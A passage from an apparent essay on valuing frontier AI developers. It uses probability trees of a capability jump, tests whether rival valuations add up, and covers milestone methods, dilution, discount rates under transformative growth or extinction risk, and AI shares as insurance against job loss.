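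Raising A's chance of winning from 30% to 40% adds about $300 billion to its valuation, while raising its no-jump value by 10% adds only $45 billion. An appraiser who spends weeks refining the no-jump forecast should therefore probably spend more than a few minutes estimating the chance of winning.

A's value depends just as much on what the winner is worth. At $12 trillion, the winner is worth about six times as much as the near-monopoly in the previous section. To justify that value, it would have to keep its lead for a long time and earn money from much of the economy. If the winner were worth only the near-monopoly's $1.98 trillion, A would be worth $616 billion, hardly more than without any jump.

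### News about a jump and news about the winner

Suppose developers B and C have the same values and chances as A, which leaves a 10% chance that somebody else wins. In trillions of dollars:

| News | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 4.10 |
| The chance of a jump rises to 30% | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 4.56 |
| A's chance of winning rises to 40%, and B's and C's fall to 25% | 1.67 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 4.10 |
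| Both | 1.88 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 4.56 |

This implies that news making a jump more likely can raise every leading developer's value at once, while news about which one will win should move value from one developer to another.

The first prediction has an exception. A developer gains from a likelier jump only if its chance of winning is above

(*N* − *L*) ÷ (*W* − *L*),

which is 4.2% here. A developer with less chance than that would rather have no jump, because it would probably lose most of its ordinary business.

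An impressive new model from A often carries both kinds of news. In the last row, B's and C's shares fall by only 2%, although both have become much less likely to win. An investor who saw that small fall might wrongly conclude that A's model hardly threatened B and C.

A chip maker that can sell to any winner should respond mainly to the first kind of news. Damodaran (2026), in *The AI Trade Deconstructed*, expects the interests of developers, their suppliers and data-centre builders to diverge, and expects investors to become less willing to raise or lower their valuations of all three together.

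### The adding-up test

Only one developer can win in this tree, so the developers' chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%. The total for the best-known developers should be somewhat lower, since a startup or a Chinese developer might win. Each company's price can look reasonable on its own even when the prices together imply chances that add up to more than 100%.

Rearranging the formula gives the chance of winning that a price implies:

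*w* = (price − (1 − *q*) × *N* − *q* × *L*) ÷ (*q* × (*W* − *L*)).

At the end of its first trading day, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion, including shares that staff and others may receive later. Reuters put OpenAI's value at $1.25 trillion in OpenAI's November funding round. With the tree's other numbers unchanged, these prices imply a 43% chance of winning for Anthropic and 26% for OpenAI, which leaves 31% for everyone else. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) counts only Anthropic's existing shares, which lowers Anthropic and OpenAI's combined chance of winning from 69% to 54%.

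An appraiser can also choose the probabilities first and solve for the prize. At a combined price of $3 trillion, the winner would have to be worth:

| Chance of a jump | Joint chance of winning 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $38.1 trillion | $27.2 trillion | $19.1 trillion |
| 25% | $16.5 trillion | $11.8 trillion | $8.3 trillion |
| 50% | $9.3 trillion | $6.7 trillion | $4.7 trillion |

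If an investor gives a jump a 10% chance and the two companies an even chance of winning it, the prize would have to be more than seven times Apple's current market value to justify today's prices for both companies. The investor should probably not pay those prices unless each company is worth much more than $600 billion without a jump.

They may well be. If Anthropic's value without a jump is Damodaran's $1.48 trillion, and OpenAI's is the $1.25 trillion that investors paid, the joint chance of winning falls to 30%. The test can therefore show that a set of beliefs is contradictory, but it can't prove that the shares are too expensive.

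The test is harder to apply to rivals with other businesses, because the appraiser has to value those businesses first and subtract them. Google's parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and was worth about $1.95 trillion in November, also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. Suppose the subtraction leaves $1 trillion each for Google's and xAI's AI models. With the same tree, each would need about an 18% chance of winning, and the four developers' chances would sum to 104%. An investor can't justify all four prices without changing another number in the tree.

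If two developers might share the win, the appraiser should replace each one's chance of winning with its expected share of the prize. Like the chances of winning, these shares can't sum to more than 100%.

### The right to stop or expand

The tree leaves out the ability of A's managers to change their plans as they learn more. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a business decision later, such as expanding or abandoning a project.

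Suppose A can build data centres for $100 billion now. There is a 25% chance that its next model makes a jump, in which case the data centres will be worth $300 billion. Otherwise A can rent them out and recover $20 billion. Their expected value is $90 billion, so A would lose $10 billion on average by building them.

A could instead spend $20 billion on a first stage that is worth nothing by itself, and build the rest only after a jump, for another $90 billion. This plan is worth 25% × ($300 billion − $90 billion) − $20 billion = $32.5 billion. It costs more in total if the jump comes, but avoids most of the spending if it doesn't. Waiting could also reduce the payoff, because rivals can use the time. If the delay cut the $300 billion to less than $170 billion, the staged plan would also lose money on average.

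*The Average of Zero and Infinity is* (The Blind Squirrel, 2026) quotes a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the same problem. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and earned $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Being wrong about the rate of growth by a single year would be enough to bankrupt the company.

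Anthropic has already given up part of its right to stop through its computing commitments. If only one side can terminate a contract, an appraiser should check which side, because a supplier's right to terminate is worth nothing to Anthropic and may hurt it.

An appraiser can also easily count option value twice. A losing developer worth $100 billion has presumably stopped buying chips it can't use. If the appraiser assumed this when estimating the $100 billion, the tree already includes the value of being able to stop.

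### Milestones and the framework of Kurz and colleagues

A more detailed tree divides the path to a jump into milestones that outsiders can observe. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of taking over most of the research work at leading developers. If it does, there is a 50% chance of a jump; otherwise there will be none. The overall chance of a jump is still 25%, and A is still worth $1.37 trillion. If AI reaches the milestone, A's value rises 56% to $2.14 trillion, before anyone has made a jump. If it becomes clear that AI won't reach it, A's value falls 56% to $600 billion.

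Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, turn this idea into a general method. They value a company's existing business in the usual way and add

the sum of *p* × *V* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*T* over all milestones − the initial investment,

where *p* is the chance of reaching a milestone, *V* its value, *T* the years until then and *r* a discount rate for that milestone. *V* includes the gain in operating cash flow and the value of later decisions that the milestone makes possible, less the costs of regulation and of carrying out the work.

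Their example is a Swiss startup that is building software to trade energy. It wanted to raise 15 million Swiss francs at a valuation of 100 million. Most of the money would arrive only if two trial customers started paying within six months. Values are in millions of francs:

| Milestone | Years away | Chance of reaching it | Value if reached | Discount rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
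| Stable system and two trial customers | 0.25 | 82% | 13.9 | 15% | 11.0 |
| Two paying customers | 0.5 | 67% | 34.9 | 20% | 21.4 |
| First recurring revenue | 1 | 52% | 79.3 | 25% | 33.0 |
| At least ten customers, and its own model in use | 2 | 38% | 198.5 | 30% | 44.6 |

The contributions total 110 million francs. Subtracting the 15 million investment and adding 5 million for the team and its intellectual property gives 100 million.

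The main advantage of this method is that two people who disagree about the total can find out why. Lowering or raising every probability by ten percentage points changes the value to 77 million or 123 million, and the last milestone accounts for about half of that range. An investor who doubts the price should therefore examine that milestone's 38% probability first.

The exact match with the startup's asking price is weaker evidence than it looks, because the valuation relies on documents from the startup, which was trying to raise money at that price. Kurz and colleagues regard the match as a sign of internal consistency and point out that the startup's own plan reached the same figure by another method, but that calculation relies on the startup's documents too. They describe the case as a demonstration of the method and acknowledge that nobody has compared the method's valuations with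 what companies later turned out to be worth.

The discount rates also double from 15% to 30% while the probabilities fall from 82% to 38%. At 15% throughout, the startup would be worth about 116 million francs. The higher rates may be right if the later milestones depend more on the state of the economy. If the higher rates only reflect a greater chance of failure, they count that risk twice, because the falling probabilities already include it.

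Adding the milestones together can also count the same value twice. If an appraiser includes the chance of later having ten paying customers in the value of having two, the appraiser counts that chance again at the last milestone. Each *V* in the formula should include only the value which that milestone adds.

The 38% is the chance of reaching the last milestone from today, so it already includes the risk of failing at the first three. Someone who mistook the four figures for the chances of reaching each milestone after the previous one would multiply them and get 11%, which would cut the last milestone's contribution from 44.6 million francs to less than 13 million.

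The biggest obstacle to modeling an AI developer's value is a lack of data. Drug companies can use decades of trials to estimate the chance that a drug passes each stage of testing. Nobody has a comparable record for AI milestones. Kurz and colleagues note that similar models of internet companies in 2000 were elegant but had little data behind them.

### Dilution on the way to the prize

Developers often sell new shares to pay for research and computing, which leaves existing owners with a smaller percentage of the company. After a funding round, an existing owner keeps

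value before the round ÷ (value before the round + new money)

of the earlier percentage. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new money at a prior valuation of $730 billion. Existing owners kept 87% of their percentage, or 86% once the round had grown to $122 billion.

Dilution compounds over several rounds. Anthropic sold new shares in February, May and November 2026, even though Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* had said that the May round gave it more money than it could spend. Someone who owned 1% before February owned about 0.81% after the public offering, not counting new shares for staff and others. That holder still did very well, because the company's value rose far more than the percentage fell.

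Dilution can reduce what a distant payoff is worth to today's shareholders. Suppose A must sell 15% of itself twice before it can reach a jump. Today's shareholders would then own 72% of the eventual winner, or about $8.7 trillion of the $12 trillion. If A raises this money only in the branches with a jump, A's value to today's shareholders falls from $1.37 trillion to $1.11 trillion.

This deduction for dilution is necessary if the $12 trillion is what the company will be worth after spending the new money, discounted to today. But if the appraiser reached $12 trillion after subtracting the years of negative cash flow that the new money pays for, deducting dilution as well counts the same cost twice.

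A developer also has to sell more of itself to raise the same amount when its valuation is low. Raising $100 billion takes 10% of a company worth $900 billion before the round, but 25% of one worth $300 billion. A developer that has just fallen behind may therefore have to sell a large stake to keep competing. A large cash reserve reduces this danger. Damodaran puts Anthropic's cash at $114 billion before its public offering, compared with about $70 billion of commitments due within a year.

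Kurz and colleagues cite an estimate that the headline valuations of American startups worth over $1 billion average 48% above the fair value of their ordinary shares, because preferred shares carry special rights. If that applied to OpenAI, its $1.25 trillion headline valuation would correspond to a fair value of about $845 billion, and the joint chance of winning in the adding-up test would fall from 69% to 55%.

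### Where the probabilities can come from

The two probabilities in the tree can easily change A's value fivefold. With the other numbers unchanged, A is worth:

| Chance of a jump | 10% chance that A wins | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.67 trillion | $0.91 trillion | $1.15 trillion |
| 25% | $0.77 trillion | $1.37 trillion | $1.96 trillion |
| 50% | $0.95 trillion | $2.14 trillion | $3.33 trillion |

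Jumps in past technologies are one starting point for estimating the chance of a jump in AI, but AI Impacts' count of them is probably too high to use directly. The trends it studied also lasted for decades, while an investor usually cares about the next few years.

Surveys of researchers are closer to the subject, but their results depend heavily on the wording. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, 69 years later, although the two questions describe almost the same achievement. Both forecasts are also three years old, and the field has changed a great deal since.

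Neither question is about one developer pulling ahead of the others. Even a perfect forecast of when AI will match human workers wouldn't provide *q* or *w*, since all the leading developers might reach that point within weeks of each other. It would be more useful to ask a forecasting panel whether any developer will lead its closest rival by at least a year at some point before 2031, and which one.

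Any estimate of the chance of a jump needs a date because a later jump is worth less today. At a 15% discount rate, a six-year delay reduces the value of a $12 trillion payoff to $5.2 trillion. A 25% chance of a jump within two years therefore supports a higher valuation than a 25% chance within ten years.

Expert panels can reduce individual bias, but they can't supply missing data. In Kurz and colleagues' method, experts compare a company's options two at a time on five criteria, such as technical feasibility and regulation. The method gives less weight to experts with a financial stake in the company. It then converts the experts' scores into probabilities using past success rates, which are only illustrative here.

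Forecasts of developers' share prices are easier to find. In early April 2026, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a median of $560 billion for Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. A week later, when Anthropic announced a much higher revenue run rate, FutureSearch raised the median to $643 billion and gave a 10% chance of more than $1.04 trillion. The actual figure was $1.28 trillion. An appraiser who had treated $1.04 trillion as the maximum would have been badly wrong, though one such miss doesn't discredit a forecaster, because a tenth of outcomes should land above a 10% threshold.

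FutureSearch gave a median forecast of $1.16 trillion for Anthropic's value 90 days after listing, with a one-in-four chance of less than $975 billion and a one-in-four chance of more than $1.4 trillion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that traders on the prediction market Polymarket had considered $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion the most likely range for its first-day value. Different ways of counting shares may explain part of the difference between such forecasts. Each forecast also combines beliefs about a jump with beliefs about ordinary growth and investors' mood, so none gives *q* directly.

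An appraiser can try to infer *q* from a share price, but the result depends on the assumed size of the prize. If A's shares traded at $1.75 trillion and its chance of winning were 30%, a $12 trillion prize would imply a 37% chance of a jump. A $6 trillion prize would imply 91%, and a $24 trillion prize would imply 17%. Using any of these percentages to judge whether A's shares are worth $1.75 trillion would be circular, because the calculation started from that price.

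Because these sources are so poor, it is better to publish a range of values than a single number. The table above gives one such range, $0.67 trillion to $3.33 trillion.

### Counting the same risk twice

Investors often use a high discount rate for young companies because many of them fail. A probability tree already has branches for failure, so an appraiser who also raises the discount rate to account for it counts that risk twice.

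Suppose the winner will be worth $48.5 trillion in ten years. Discounted at 15% a year, that is $12 trillion today, so a 7.5% chance of winning adds $0.9 trillion to A's value. But if the appraiser reached 15% by adding five points to a 10% rate for the risk that A loses, that risk is counted twice, because the 7.5% already includes it. The correct rate is then 10%, which makes the winner worth $18.7 trillion today and A's chance of winning worth $1.4 trillion. Over ten years, the extra five points have the same effect as another 36% chance of total failure.

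The discount rate should still be higher than the interest rate on safe government bonds if A's shares tend to fall when investors' other assets do, because that risk remains even when every probability in the tree is correct.

Probabilities taken from market prices need different treatment. As Wang and Chen explain, such prices combine a risk-adjusted probability with a discount for time. Suppose a contract costs $20 and pays $100 in a year if there is a jump, and safe bonds pay 5%. The market's risk-adjusted probability is then 21%, even if everyone believes the true chance is 25%. An appraiser who uses the 21% should discount at the safe rate, because the lower probability already accounts for the risk investors take.

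### Treating rivals' chances as independent

If A, B and C each have a 30% chance of winning a prize that only one of them can win, someone who treats those chances as independent will calculate a 22% chance that at least two of them win, when the true chance is zero, and a 34% chance that none of them wins, when the true chance is 10%.

The developers' fortunes also depend on a shared event, because nobody wins the prize without a jump. An investor who buys all of A, B and C for $4.1 trillion faces these outcomes:

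| Outcome | Probability | Value of all three |
|---|---|---|
| No jump | 75% | $1.8 trillion |
| One of the three wins | 22.5% | $12.2 trillion |
| Somebody else wins | 2.5% | $0.3 trillion |

Owning all three developers triples the chance of holding the winner, from 7.5% to 22.5%. But the investor still has a 77.5% chance of losing more than half the money, because owning more developers doesn't help if the jump never comes.

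### Choosing the prize to fit the price

A large enough prize can justify any price, even if the chance of winning it is small. If A is worth $600 billion without winning, a 2% chance of a $45.6 trillion prize makes it worth $1.5 trillion. But an appraiser who starts with the $1.5 trillion and picks a prize to match it learns nothing about A.

The Blind Squirrel reports a joke among technology investors that the average of zero and infinity is infinity. If the prize were infinite, a single share would have infinite expected value, so investors couldn't use the calculation to decide what price to pay. Replacing infinity with $120 trillion, roughly a year of world output, gives a finite but unreliable answer, because nobody has evidence good enough to distinguish a 1% chance of that prize from a 0.1% chance. The first is worth $1.2 trillion and the second $120 billion.

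Very large market estimates encourage this error. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had put its total addressable market at $30 trillion a year, about the size of the US economy. Anthropic would earn that much only if it made every sale in the market, so the estimate is an upper limit on its sales and does not measure the probability of reaching it.

It is safer to estimate the value of winning from revenue, margins and the length of the lead before looking at the share price. The reverse valuation in the earlier section starts from Anthropic's current revenue and shows that, with a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, a winner worth $12 trillion would need about $5.1 trillion of revenue in year ten, or 4% of today's world output. With a 15% discount rate and a 25% margin, it would need about $19.4 trillion, or 16%.

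## Choosing a discount rate when AI may transform the whole economy

Using an ordinary discount rate means assuming that an extra dollar will matter about as much to an investor in good outcomes as in bad ones. A jump large enough to make developer A worth $12 trillion would probably also change interest rates, wages and how much A's shareholders need the money.

An extra dollar is worth more to someone with little to spend. Under a common assumption, logarithmic utility, its worth is inversely proportional to spending, so a person whose spending doubles values an extra dollar half as much. An appraiser can include this by adjusting the chance of a jump:

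adjusted chance = *q* × *m* ÷ (*q* × *m* + 1 − *q*),

where *q* is the true chance and *m* is what an extra dollar is worth to the investor after a jump, compared with its worth if there is no jump. Here is the probability tree from the previous section for three investors, treating its values as already discounted at the safe interest rate:

| Investor's spending after a jump | Worth of an extra dollar | Adjusted chance of a jump | Value of A |
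|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 0.5 | 14% | $1.04 trillion |
| Stays the same | 1 | 25% | $1.37 trillion |
| Halves | 2 | 40% | $1.83 trillion |

The three investors agree on every probability and payoff. If most of A's value arrives in ten years, their disagreement is equivalent to changing the discount rate by just under three percentage points a year in either direction. A has only one market price, so the third investor should own more of it than the first.

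### Why growth or catastrophe can raise interest rates

Someone deciding whether to save compares a dollar spent now with the 1 + *r* dollars it will become in a year. Interest rates settle where the two are equally attractive:

worth of a dollar now = *β* × (1 + *r*) × worth of a dollar next year.

People are impatient, so *β* is slightly below 1. If consumption grows at a rate *g*, a dollar's worth falls by a factor of (1 + *g*)^(1 ÷ *σ*), where *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. Solving for the interest rate gives approximately

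*r* = *ρ* + *g* ÷ *σ*,

where *ρ* is impatience expressed as a yearly rate. Economists call this the Ramsey rule. It gives the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) sets *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1. With those values, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30%, the paper's threshold for transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%. The rate rises because people who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them much higher interest rates.

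The higher rate applies only to the years of fast growth. If rates are 2% for ten years and 31% for the next ten, $100 due in year 20 is worth $5.50 today, compared with $67 if rates stay at 2%. But a company whose cash flow keeps pace with the economy would earn about 12 times as much in year 20 as it would without the fast growth, which almost exactly cancels the higher rate. An appraiser who forecasts revenue from an economy growing by 30% a year but discounts it at today's rates will greatly overvalue the company, while one who combines a 31% rate with ordinary revenue growth will undervalue it.

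The two effects cancel only when *σ* is 1. At 0.5, which is within the usual range of estimates, the interest rate would be 61%, and a company that grew only as fast as the economy would lose value. Chow and colleagues therefore consider share prices a much less reliable sign of investors' expectations about AI than interest rates.

A modest chance of fast growth has a smaller effect. With a 10% chance that consumption grows by 30% next year and a 90% chance that it grows by 1%, the one-year rate is 4.3%.

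Interest rates also rise if investors expect a catastrophe. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that investors place no value on payments that would arrive after human extinction. A 2% yearly chance of extinction would raise a 2% interest rate to about 4.1%, because savers would want compensation for the risk of never spending the money. Extreme abundance could have the same effect, since money would be worthless to people who already had everything they wanted.

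Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth, using inflation-linked bonds and surveys covering 89 countries. However, they had to extrapolate from economies growing by a few percent a year to one growing by 30%. In an earlier version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was probably a long way off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

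### Why rates might stay low

Uncertainty about growth pushes interest rates down, because people save more to protect themselves against a bad outcome. If growth follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the Ramsey rule gains another term:

*r* = *ρ* + *g* ÷ *σ* − variance of growth ÷ (2 × *σ*²).

With *σ* at 1 and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the last term lowers the rate by two points.

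The discount rate also depends on the type of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues discuss a related argument by the economist Philip Trammell, that new products can keep extra money valuable to people however rich they become. Someone who expects AI to produce a cure for ageing in 20 years has a good reason to save for it.

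Bond buyers might also miss out on the growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, rises from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in this model AI can shift wealth towards owners of risky assets. Bondholders who don't share in those gains, or whose wages fall, may expect to be poorer even as the economy grows.

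An earlier model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) suggests the opposite. In it, households compete to accumulate wealth before transformative AI arrives because wealthier households will control more of the AI. This competition raises interest rates well before the breakthrough, yet households accept lower returns on productive capital because owning it has strategic value. The interest rate on loans can therefore diverge from the discount rate an appraiser should use for a developer's shares.

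The evidence from model releases is mixed. Andrews and Farboodi found that US government bond yields fell around major releases, but *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) found that they rose around open-weight releases.

The safer way to set a discount rate is to start from current yields on long-term inflation-linked bonds, add expected inflation, and use a higher rate only in the branches of the tree with fast growth. An appraiser shouldn't simply add 30 points to the rate because AI might transform the economy. If the tree has a separate extinction branch, the discount rate shouldn't also include extinction risk.

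### When one company's risk becomes everybody's

Investors can remove much of the risk of a single company by owning shares in many others, so they usually demand a higher return only for the risk that remains. They measure that risk with beta, the percentage by which a share tends to move when the whole market moves by 1%.

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) argues that a new technology's beta rises as it spreads. In the paper's model, nobody knows at first how productive the technology is. Companies try it on a small scale, where failure would hurt only a few of them, and the whole economy adopts it if the results are good enough. Adoption is irreversible. After that, disappointing results from the technology lower everyone's wealth, so investors can no longer avoid the risk by diversifying.

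Good news can then raise a company's expected cash flow, which increases its price, but also its discount rate, which reduces it. Suppose A will generate $50 billion of cash next year, growing by 4% a year. With a safe rate of 4%, an equity premium of 5% and a beta of 1, its discount rate is 9% and it is worth $1 trillion. If wide adoption raises its beta to 2, its discount rate rises to 14% and its value falls to $500 billion. Even if the same news raised its cash flow by 50%, A would be worth only $750 billion.

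Pástor and Veronesi use this mechanism to explain why technology shares often soar and then crash even when investors are rational. The beta of the NASDAQ index, which contains many technology companies, doubled between 1997 and 2002, while its volatility tripled. Share prices reached their low in 2002, which is when, in their model, the internet was generally adopted. They find a similar pattern in American railway shares, whose beta rose sharply in the 1850s and fell after 1857.

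Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, accept that the risk spreads but doubt that it causes crashes. Using Pástor and Veronesi's code, they found that prices crash in the main version of the model only if the economy must decide on one fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Near that date, a little good news can change the outcome from never adopting to adopting immediately. If companies can adopt whenever they like, the risk builds up gradually and prices keep rising.

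Gutierrez and Ready also point out that the mechanism predicts falling prices while expected profits are still rising. But when the internet bubble burst, profitability was falling sharply, which is an ordinary reason for shares to fall. In the recent AI boom, they found that profitability and prices rose together. Their criticism weakens the case for expecting a crash after good AI news, but an appraiser still has reason to raise A's beta gradually as more of the economy comes to depend on AI. A beta measured when A sold mainly to programmers will probably be too low once banks, hospitals and governments all rely on it.

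### When AI shares act as insurance

An asset that pays out when its owner is in trouble warrants a lower discount rate. People buy fire insurance even though they expect to lose money on it, because it pays out when they need the money most. Shares in AI developers could similarly insure someone who might lose their wages to AI.

*Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012) models an economy in which innovation increases total output but hurts existing companies, which lose business to new ones, and older workers, whose skills lose value. Much of the gain goes to future innovators, who can't agree in advance to share it because they haven't yet entered the economy. Even a diversified investor therefore faces what the paper calls displacement risk.

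Kogan, summarising the research for HuffPost, said that innovation displaces the average growth company less than the average value company (one whose shares are cheap relative to its assets or earnings). Investors may therefore accept lower returns on growth shares. Gârleanu and colleagues use this to help explain why value shares have historically earned more.

Shares in a single AI developer are poor insurance, however. In the probability tree, A loses in 70% of jumps, which would leave a displaced worker with lower wages and nearly worthless shares. Owning A, B and C together gives a 90% chance of holding shares in the winner.

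AI shares can also be the opposite of insurance, because they can pay most when investors are already richer. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates from technology companies' investment plans that a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. In the paper's model, the typical investor gets richer in a boom, so AI shares are worth less to that investor than their average payoff suggests and have to offer a higher return.

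The size of this effect depends on how large a share of the economy AI becomes. With moderate risk aversion, the equity premium in Wachter and Wachter's model rises from 0.4% to 3.5% if AI comes to dominate the economy, while the safe rate rises from 3.6% to 4.2%. If AI remains only 8% of the economy, the premium barely changes. These premiums are for a claim on all consumption. Investors would probably demand a larger premium on a developer's shares, which are more exposed to AI.

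### Chen's model

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) calculates how much the insurance might be worth. In the model, a typical household trades listed shares, while a separate group of AI owners holds private AI companies. Each year there is a small chance of a singularity, which here means a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it. The household's consumption therefore falls by 25%.

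Listed AI companies pay 15% of all dividends at the start. In a singularity, they gain a fifth of other companies' share, which raises their own to 32%. Total dividends also grow by half, so AI dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' dividends grow by only 20%.

The ratio of a share's price to its yearly dividend is

*X* ÷ (1 − *X*), where

*X* = *β* × (1 + *g*)^(1 − *γ*) × [1 − *p* + *p* × (1 − *ξ*) × *M* × *D*].

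Here *p* is the yearly chance of a singularity, *ξ* is the chance that a singularity causes extinction, and *D* is the factor by which the share's dividend grows if people survive. *M* is the factor by which a singularity raises the value of an extra dollar to the household. Chen sets risk aversion, *γ*, at 4, so *M* is 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2. With *β* at 0.96 and ordinary growth of 2%, the part of the formula before the square brackets is 0.905.

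If *p* is 1% and there is no extinction risk, *X* is 0.987 for AI shares and 0.930 for others. The formula gives price-dividend ratios of about 76 and 13, so AI shares look almost six times as expensive. With no chance of a singularity, both ratios would be 9.5.

Chen's exact calculation gives price-dividend ratios of 26.5 for AI shares and 13.3 for others, so AI shares are only twice as expensive relative to dividends. The formula is a shortcut that assumes AI shares have the same ratio after a singularity as before it, as if every later singularity would again more than double AI companies' share of dividends. That share can't exceed 100%, so it grows proportionally less with each singularity, from 15% to 32%, then to 46% and 56%. In the exact calculation, the ratio for AI shares therefore falls to about 19.5 after the first singularity and 17.6 after the second.

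The shortcut overstates the price so much because *X* is close to 1, where a small error in *X* causes a huge error in the price. If *p* rose from 1% to just under 1.2%, the shortcut would give an infinite price, although the exact price stays finite until *p* reaches about 2.8%. The shortcut works for non-AI shares because their dividends grow by the same factor in every singularity.

The exact ratios imply expected returns of about 7.3% a year on AI shares and 9.9% on others, so the insurance that AI shares provide lowers their discount rate by about 2.6 percentage points. This difference is more useful to an appraiser than the returns themselves, because the same assumptions imply a safe interest rate above 10%, far more than government bonds pay.

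The result also depends on the household becoming poorer. If the household kept more than two thirds of its share of consumption instead of half, a singularity would make it richer, as in Wachter and Wachter's model. Chen notes that the NASDAQ has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which is consistent with investors paying for insurance. But faster earnings growth explains part of that gap, and both indexes contain many AI companies.

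AI agents wrote most of *Hedging the Singularity*. Chen supplied an outline and 25 automated tests, chose the best of five drafts, and corrected a few errors by hand. The tests also caught invented data in the opening figure. Chen's preface lists remaining problems, including missing citations and a proposition about households blocking AI development that holds only if there is no extinction risk. None of this affects the ratios of 26.5 and 13.3, which anyone can reproduce from the stated assumptions.

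### How extinction risk weakens the insurance

Insurance is useless if nobody survives to collect it. These are Chen's exact price-dividend ratios:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, no extinction risk | Other shares, no extinction risk | AI shares, 20% extinction risk | Other shares, 20% extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
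| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, adding a 20% risk that it causes extinction lowers the valuation ratio of AI shares by 23% and that of other shares by 10%. AI shares lose more because more of their value comes from the years after a singularity. Their ratio falls from 2 times that of other shares to 1.7 times.

The model sets consumption after extinction to zero, which Chen lists among the errors. Taken literally, this would make an extra dollar infinitely valuable, even though nobody would be alive to value it. The price formula avoids the problem by leaving out extinction outcomes.

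An investor who expects both enormous gains and a serious risk of extinction should be careful about paying extra for AI shares as insurance, because the shares protect against losing a job to AI but not against AI killing everyone.

### What changes when AI developers list their shares

Chen's household has to rely on listed AI shares because it can't buy founders' stakes, shares in private developers or companies that don't exist yet. If it could buy enough of these to keep its full share of consumption, a singularity would make it 50% richer. The ratio for AI shares would then fall from 26.5 to about 9.1, compared with 8.8 for other shares, and the insurance premium would almost disappear.

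Anthropic's listing in November 2026 was a step in that direction. Ordinary investors can now buy its shares directly, instead of relying on chip makers or large technology companies for exposure to AI. But the offering covered less than a tenth of its existing shares, OpenAI is still private, and investors can't yet buy a stake in a developer that will be founded in 2030. An appraiser who includes an insurance premium in A's price should reduce that premium as more developers list and early owners sell.

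Government payments to displaced workers would have a similar effect. In Chen's extension of the model, the state taxes AI owners after a singularity, loses part of the money to waste, and gives the rest to the household. With a 10% tax and Chen's assumptions about waste, the ratio for AI shares falls from 26.5 to about 15. A windfall tax could therefore lower A's value even if A didn't pay it, because A's shares would be less useful as insurance.

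### Which rate to use

To account for the investor's circumstances, an appraiser can adjust either the chance of a jump or the discount rate, but not both. The following rules adjust the rate, starting from the return the investor would demand from a company with similar ordinary risks.

**Workers whose jobs AI could replace** can reasonably take two or three percentage points off the discount rate, but only for a mix of developers and only for as many shares as it would take to replace their lost wages. Any shares beyond that are an ordinary investment. The lower rate justifies owning more shares at the market price, but not paying more than that price.

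**Employees of a developer** should add several percentage points to the discount rate for their employer's shares. In the probability tree, A is worth about $820 billion to an employee whose spending would double if A won and halve if it lost, compared with $1.37 trillion to someone whose spending wouldn't change. Shares in rival developers would be better insurance against the employer losing.

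Wealthy investors who live mainly off shares would probably get richer from AI, so they should add about three percentage points to their discount rate if they expect AI to spread through most of the economy, and less if they don't.

**Pension funds and others with fixed payments to make** should first buy bonds that match those payments, because a rise in interest rates would then reduce the value of the bonds and the payments by about the same amount. They can treat developers' shares like any other risky investment rather than as insurance, since a jump in AI capability wouldn't increase what they owe.

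**Appraisers estimating a market price** need the discount rate of the investors likely to buy the shares, regardless of the appraisers' own circumstances. Large, diversified investors hold most of the money, so the main estimate should not lower the rate to reflect the shares' value as insurance against lost wages. A second estimate with a rate two or three percentage points lower shows how much of the price would depend on buyers who fear for their wages.

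## What stock and bond prices have done after capability news

An appraiser can check a valuation against past market reactions. Suppose the valuation implies that a new model should raise developer A's shares by a third, but similar news has moved comparable shares by only 2%. Either investors had mostly expected the earlier news, or the valuation overstates the value of such news.

Researchers measure these reactions with event studies, which compare how prices moved around a piece of news with how they would normally have moved.

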